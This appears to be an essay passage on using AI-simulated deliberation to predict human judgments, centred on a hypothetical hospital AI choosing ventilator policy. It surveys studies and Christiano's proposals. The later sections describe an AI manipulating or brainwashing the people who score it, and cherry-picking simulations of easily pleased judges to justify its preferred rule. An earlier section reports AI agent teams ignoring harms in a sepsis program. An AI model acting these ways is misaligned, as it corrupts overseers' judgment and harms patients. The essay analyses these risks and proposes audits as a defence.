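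These tests measure only how well the agents predict the judgments of groups. The organizers never released individual answers from the later stages, so nobody can tell whether any agent reached the same final views as the respondent it simulated. The simulated debates were also much less substantial than the real three-day session, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. A stronger model with a long record of Hugh's decisions might do much better, but it would have to do so on real evenings before anyone relied on it.

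### Good talk is not a good prediction

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed these failures. Jang and colleagues had two other models grade the debates. Groups in which no agent changed its position scored at least as well as the rest on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to others.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The discussions were close in quality to those of a human deliberative poll. But the agents' opening views were only about a third as varied as those of real assembly members. The agents' views also moved slightly apart during discussion, whereas the real members' views had moved closer together.

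Flechtner's main measure compares participants' reasons with their conclusions. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a few policies. A group scores higher the more closely each pair's level of agreement about the considerations matches their level of agreement about the policies. Real assemblies improved by 0.099 on average, and AI groups with detailed instructions improved by 0.029. The AI groups did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, and got worse on some contested ones, including Swiss health care reform. Hugh's question about age is more like the contested ones.

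In a pilot of 60 more discussions, Flechtner assigned the agents viewpoints drawn from clusters of real citizens' answers. The agents' opening views then differed more than real people's do. After talking, the agents agreed more about the considerations but no more about the policies, while real citizens came to agree more about both. Flechtner infers that the models fit their reasons to their conclusions. That may be right, but the pilot was small, and agents that politely conceded every point while keeping their recommendations would produce the same pattern.

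This research measures whether a group's reasons and conclusions fit together. A simulated group could score perfectly and still reach conclusions that no real group would, so the research is only indirect evidence about how well simulations predict real groups. It is a good reason not to trust a simulated discussion just because it reads well.

### Agents that speak for real people

Arthur could ask the real geriatrician to send an AI agent that has interviewed her, instead of inventing a geriatrician. She could then read what the agent told Hugh and correct it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works like this. Each user's agent keeps notes from an interview, joins discussions while the user is away and helps choose a consensus statement.

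Opinions the agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the specific topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that an agent should ask the geriatrician about ventilators rather than infer her view from a general profile.

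Users could correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and colleagues measured how varied the opinions were and how often users corrected them, but not whether the opinions were accurate, so we can't tell which from their figures. Hugh therefore shouldn't treat the geriatrician's silence as approval.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) describes a study in which groups of agents divided a budget among four safety priorities on behalf of simulated people. Across 5,947 discussions, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on one particular model also had more influence. Arthur's prediction of Hugh's evening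 could similarly depend on how talkative it happens to make the geriatrician. Arthur could check by predicting the same evening with her speaking first, with her speaking last, and with her saying half as much.

The researchers also tried the process with 746 real people. On a ten-point scale, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 when they joined four AI agents in the discussion, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget. Participants represented by an agent generally agreed that it had done so accurately. But the agent was repeating views they had just given in an interview, which is much easier than predicting what they would think after hearing new arguments. Satisfaction and perceived fairness are therefore little evidence that the process predicts people's judgment, though they help show whether people would accept it.

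The real Hugh could talk to simulated participants, a compromise suggested by the version in which people spoke for themselves. Arthur would then no longer have to predict Hugh's reactions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, since 4,088 conversations between people and a language model shifted opinions on policy in much the same way as deliberative polls had. But the conversations spread people's opinions further apart, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. Hugh would also have to spend his evenings on this, so it would suit only the more important decisions.

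### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

AI agents that behave well alone can behave worse in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the single agent and the team each had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

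The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and only 1 to 5 points with the two weakest. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap, though. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

On the sepsis task, the cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they noticed it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one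 agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

All the models were Anthropic's, and the teams were building things rather than helping someone reflect. But a group of AIs could fail Hugh in a similar way. If one agent covers survival forecasts, another ethics and a third the law, each might treat the case of the 71-year-old and the 72-year-old as another agent's subject. Hugh could assign one agent to look for what the others have missed.

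### Waiting for real people to decide

Christiano later preferred reflection that actually happens. In this approach, an AI keeps people safe, lets them deliberate however they like, preserves their options in the meantime, and does what they want once they have worked it out. Much later, when they understand the situation better than the AI did, they score its behavior. The AI chooses its actions now based on the score it predicts.

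One of Christiano's reasons is that people in an invented process may live in conditions so unlike ours that they reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Another is that it is unclear whether an AI could reason well about such an abstract process. Under the newer approach, the AI can follow a good policy without knowing what people will eventually decide, and Christiano doesn't expect it to predict their statements in detail. Arthur would not need to simulate a geriatrician, because Hugh could meet the real one. Being hard to predict would no longer count against choosing someone to deliberate with Hugh.

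One drawback of deliberating with real people is delay. Arthur can preserve Hugh's options by keeping the hospital's current practice while Hugh thinks, but a patient who needs the last ventilator tonight can't wait for him to finish. Real deliberation also takes up the participants' time, and Hugh still has to decide whom to invite.

A deeper problem is that the AI now shares a world with the people who will judge it. If the right answer is whatever they conclude, the AI has a reason to influence their conclusion. Christiano tentatively suggests asking, for each short period such as an hour, how much of what a person values was lost through the way they changed during it. The AI's final score is then multiplied by the fraction that survived each period. If fifteen periods are harmless and in the sixteenth the AI brainwashes Hugh, so that only 5 percent survives, a perfect final score of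 1 falls to 0.05. Averaging the sixteen fractions instead would give 0.94, which would hardly penalize the brainwashing.

Multiplying the numbers, however, turns small losses into a large one. If Hugh lost just 0.1 percent each hour, less than 0.02 percent would be left after a year, so ordinary growth would have to count as almost no loss. Christiano sees many problems with combining the numbers in this way. People must also be able to recognize tampering, which requires them to understand whatever the AI understands about how it is affecting them. Christiano also concedes that people might say all is well when it isn't, if admitting that their past went wrong would lead the AI to choose a future in which they never exist.

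### An AI that predicts its own judges

Arthur has more direct control when the evening is hypothetical, because it makes up both the people Hugh meets and his reaction to them. Arthur's errors could unintentionally work in its favor. Peng and colleagues found that twins were friendlier to technology than the people they represented, and more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. Simulated residents may therefore be too comfortable with an AI that allocates ventilators. The twins' answers were also closer to the answers the model gave when it knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers. If Arthur plays all twelve residents and they all approve of its proposal, much of that approval may reflect Arthur's views rather than the residents'.

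Choosing among simulations can make this worse. Suppose there are twenty equally plausible ways to simulate Hugh's evening with the geriatrician, and they give the age rule an average rating of 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average is below the lottery's 0.55, so Arthur should choose the lottery. But the highest of the twenty ratings will typically be about 0.62. If Arthur is free to use that one, it can justify adopting the rule with a simulation as plausible as any of the others. This can happen without Arthur planning it. If its developers reward it for high predicted ratings, and the same training also shapes the predictions, it may learn to simulate people who are easily pleased.

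The obvious defense is to have a separate system make the predictions. Its developers would reward it only for matching what real people conclude, and they wouldn't tell it which action Arthur prefers. Using several companies' models would be of limited help, since all six that Jang and colleagues tested ended with the same wrong majority.

The developers would also have to compare predictions with real evenings, chosen at random so that Arthur can't tell in advance which ones they will check. If individual predictions typically miss by 0.25, they would need about 200 real evenings for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average bias of 0.05 in Arthur's favor. A large hospital system could probably manage that for one kind of decision. But it could check only evenings that people can actually hold, so if Arthur claims to know what Hugh would think after ten years of discussion, nobody can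 test that claim before Arthur acts on it.
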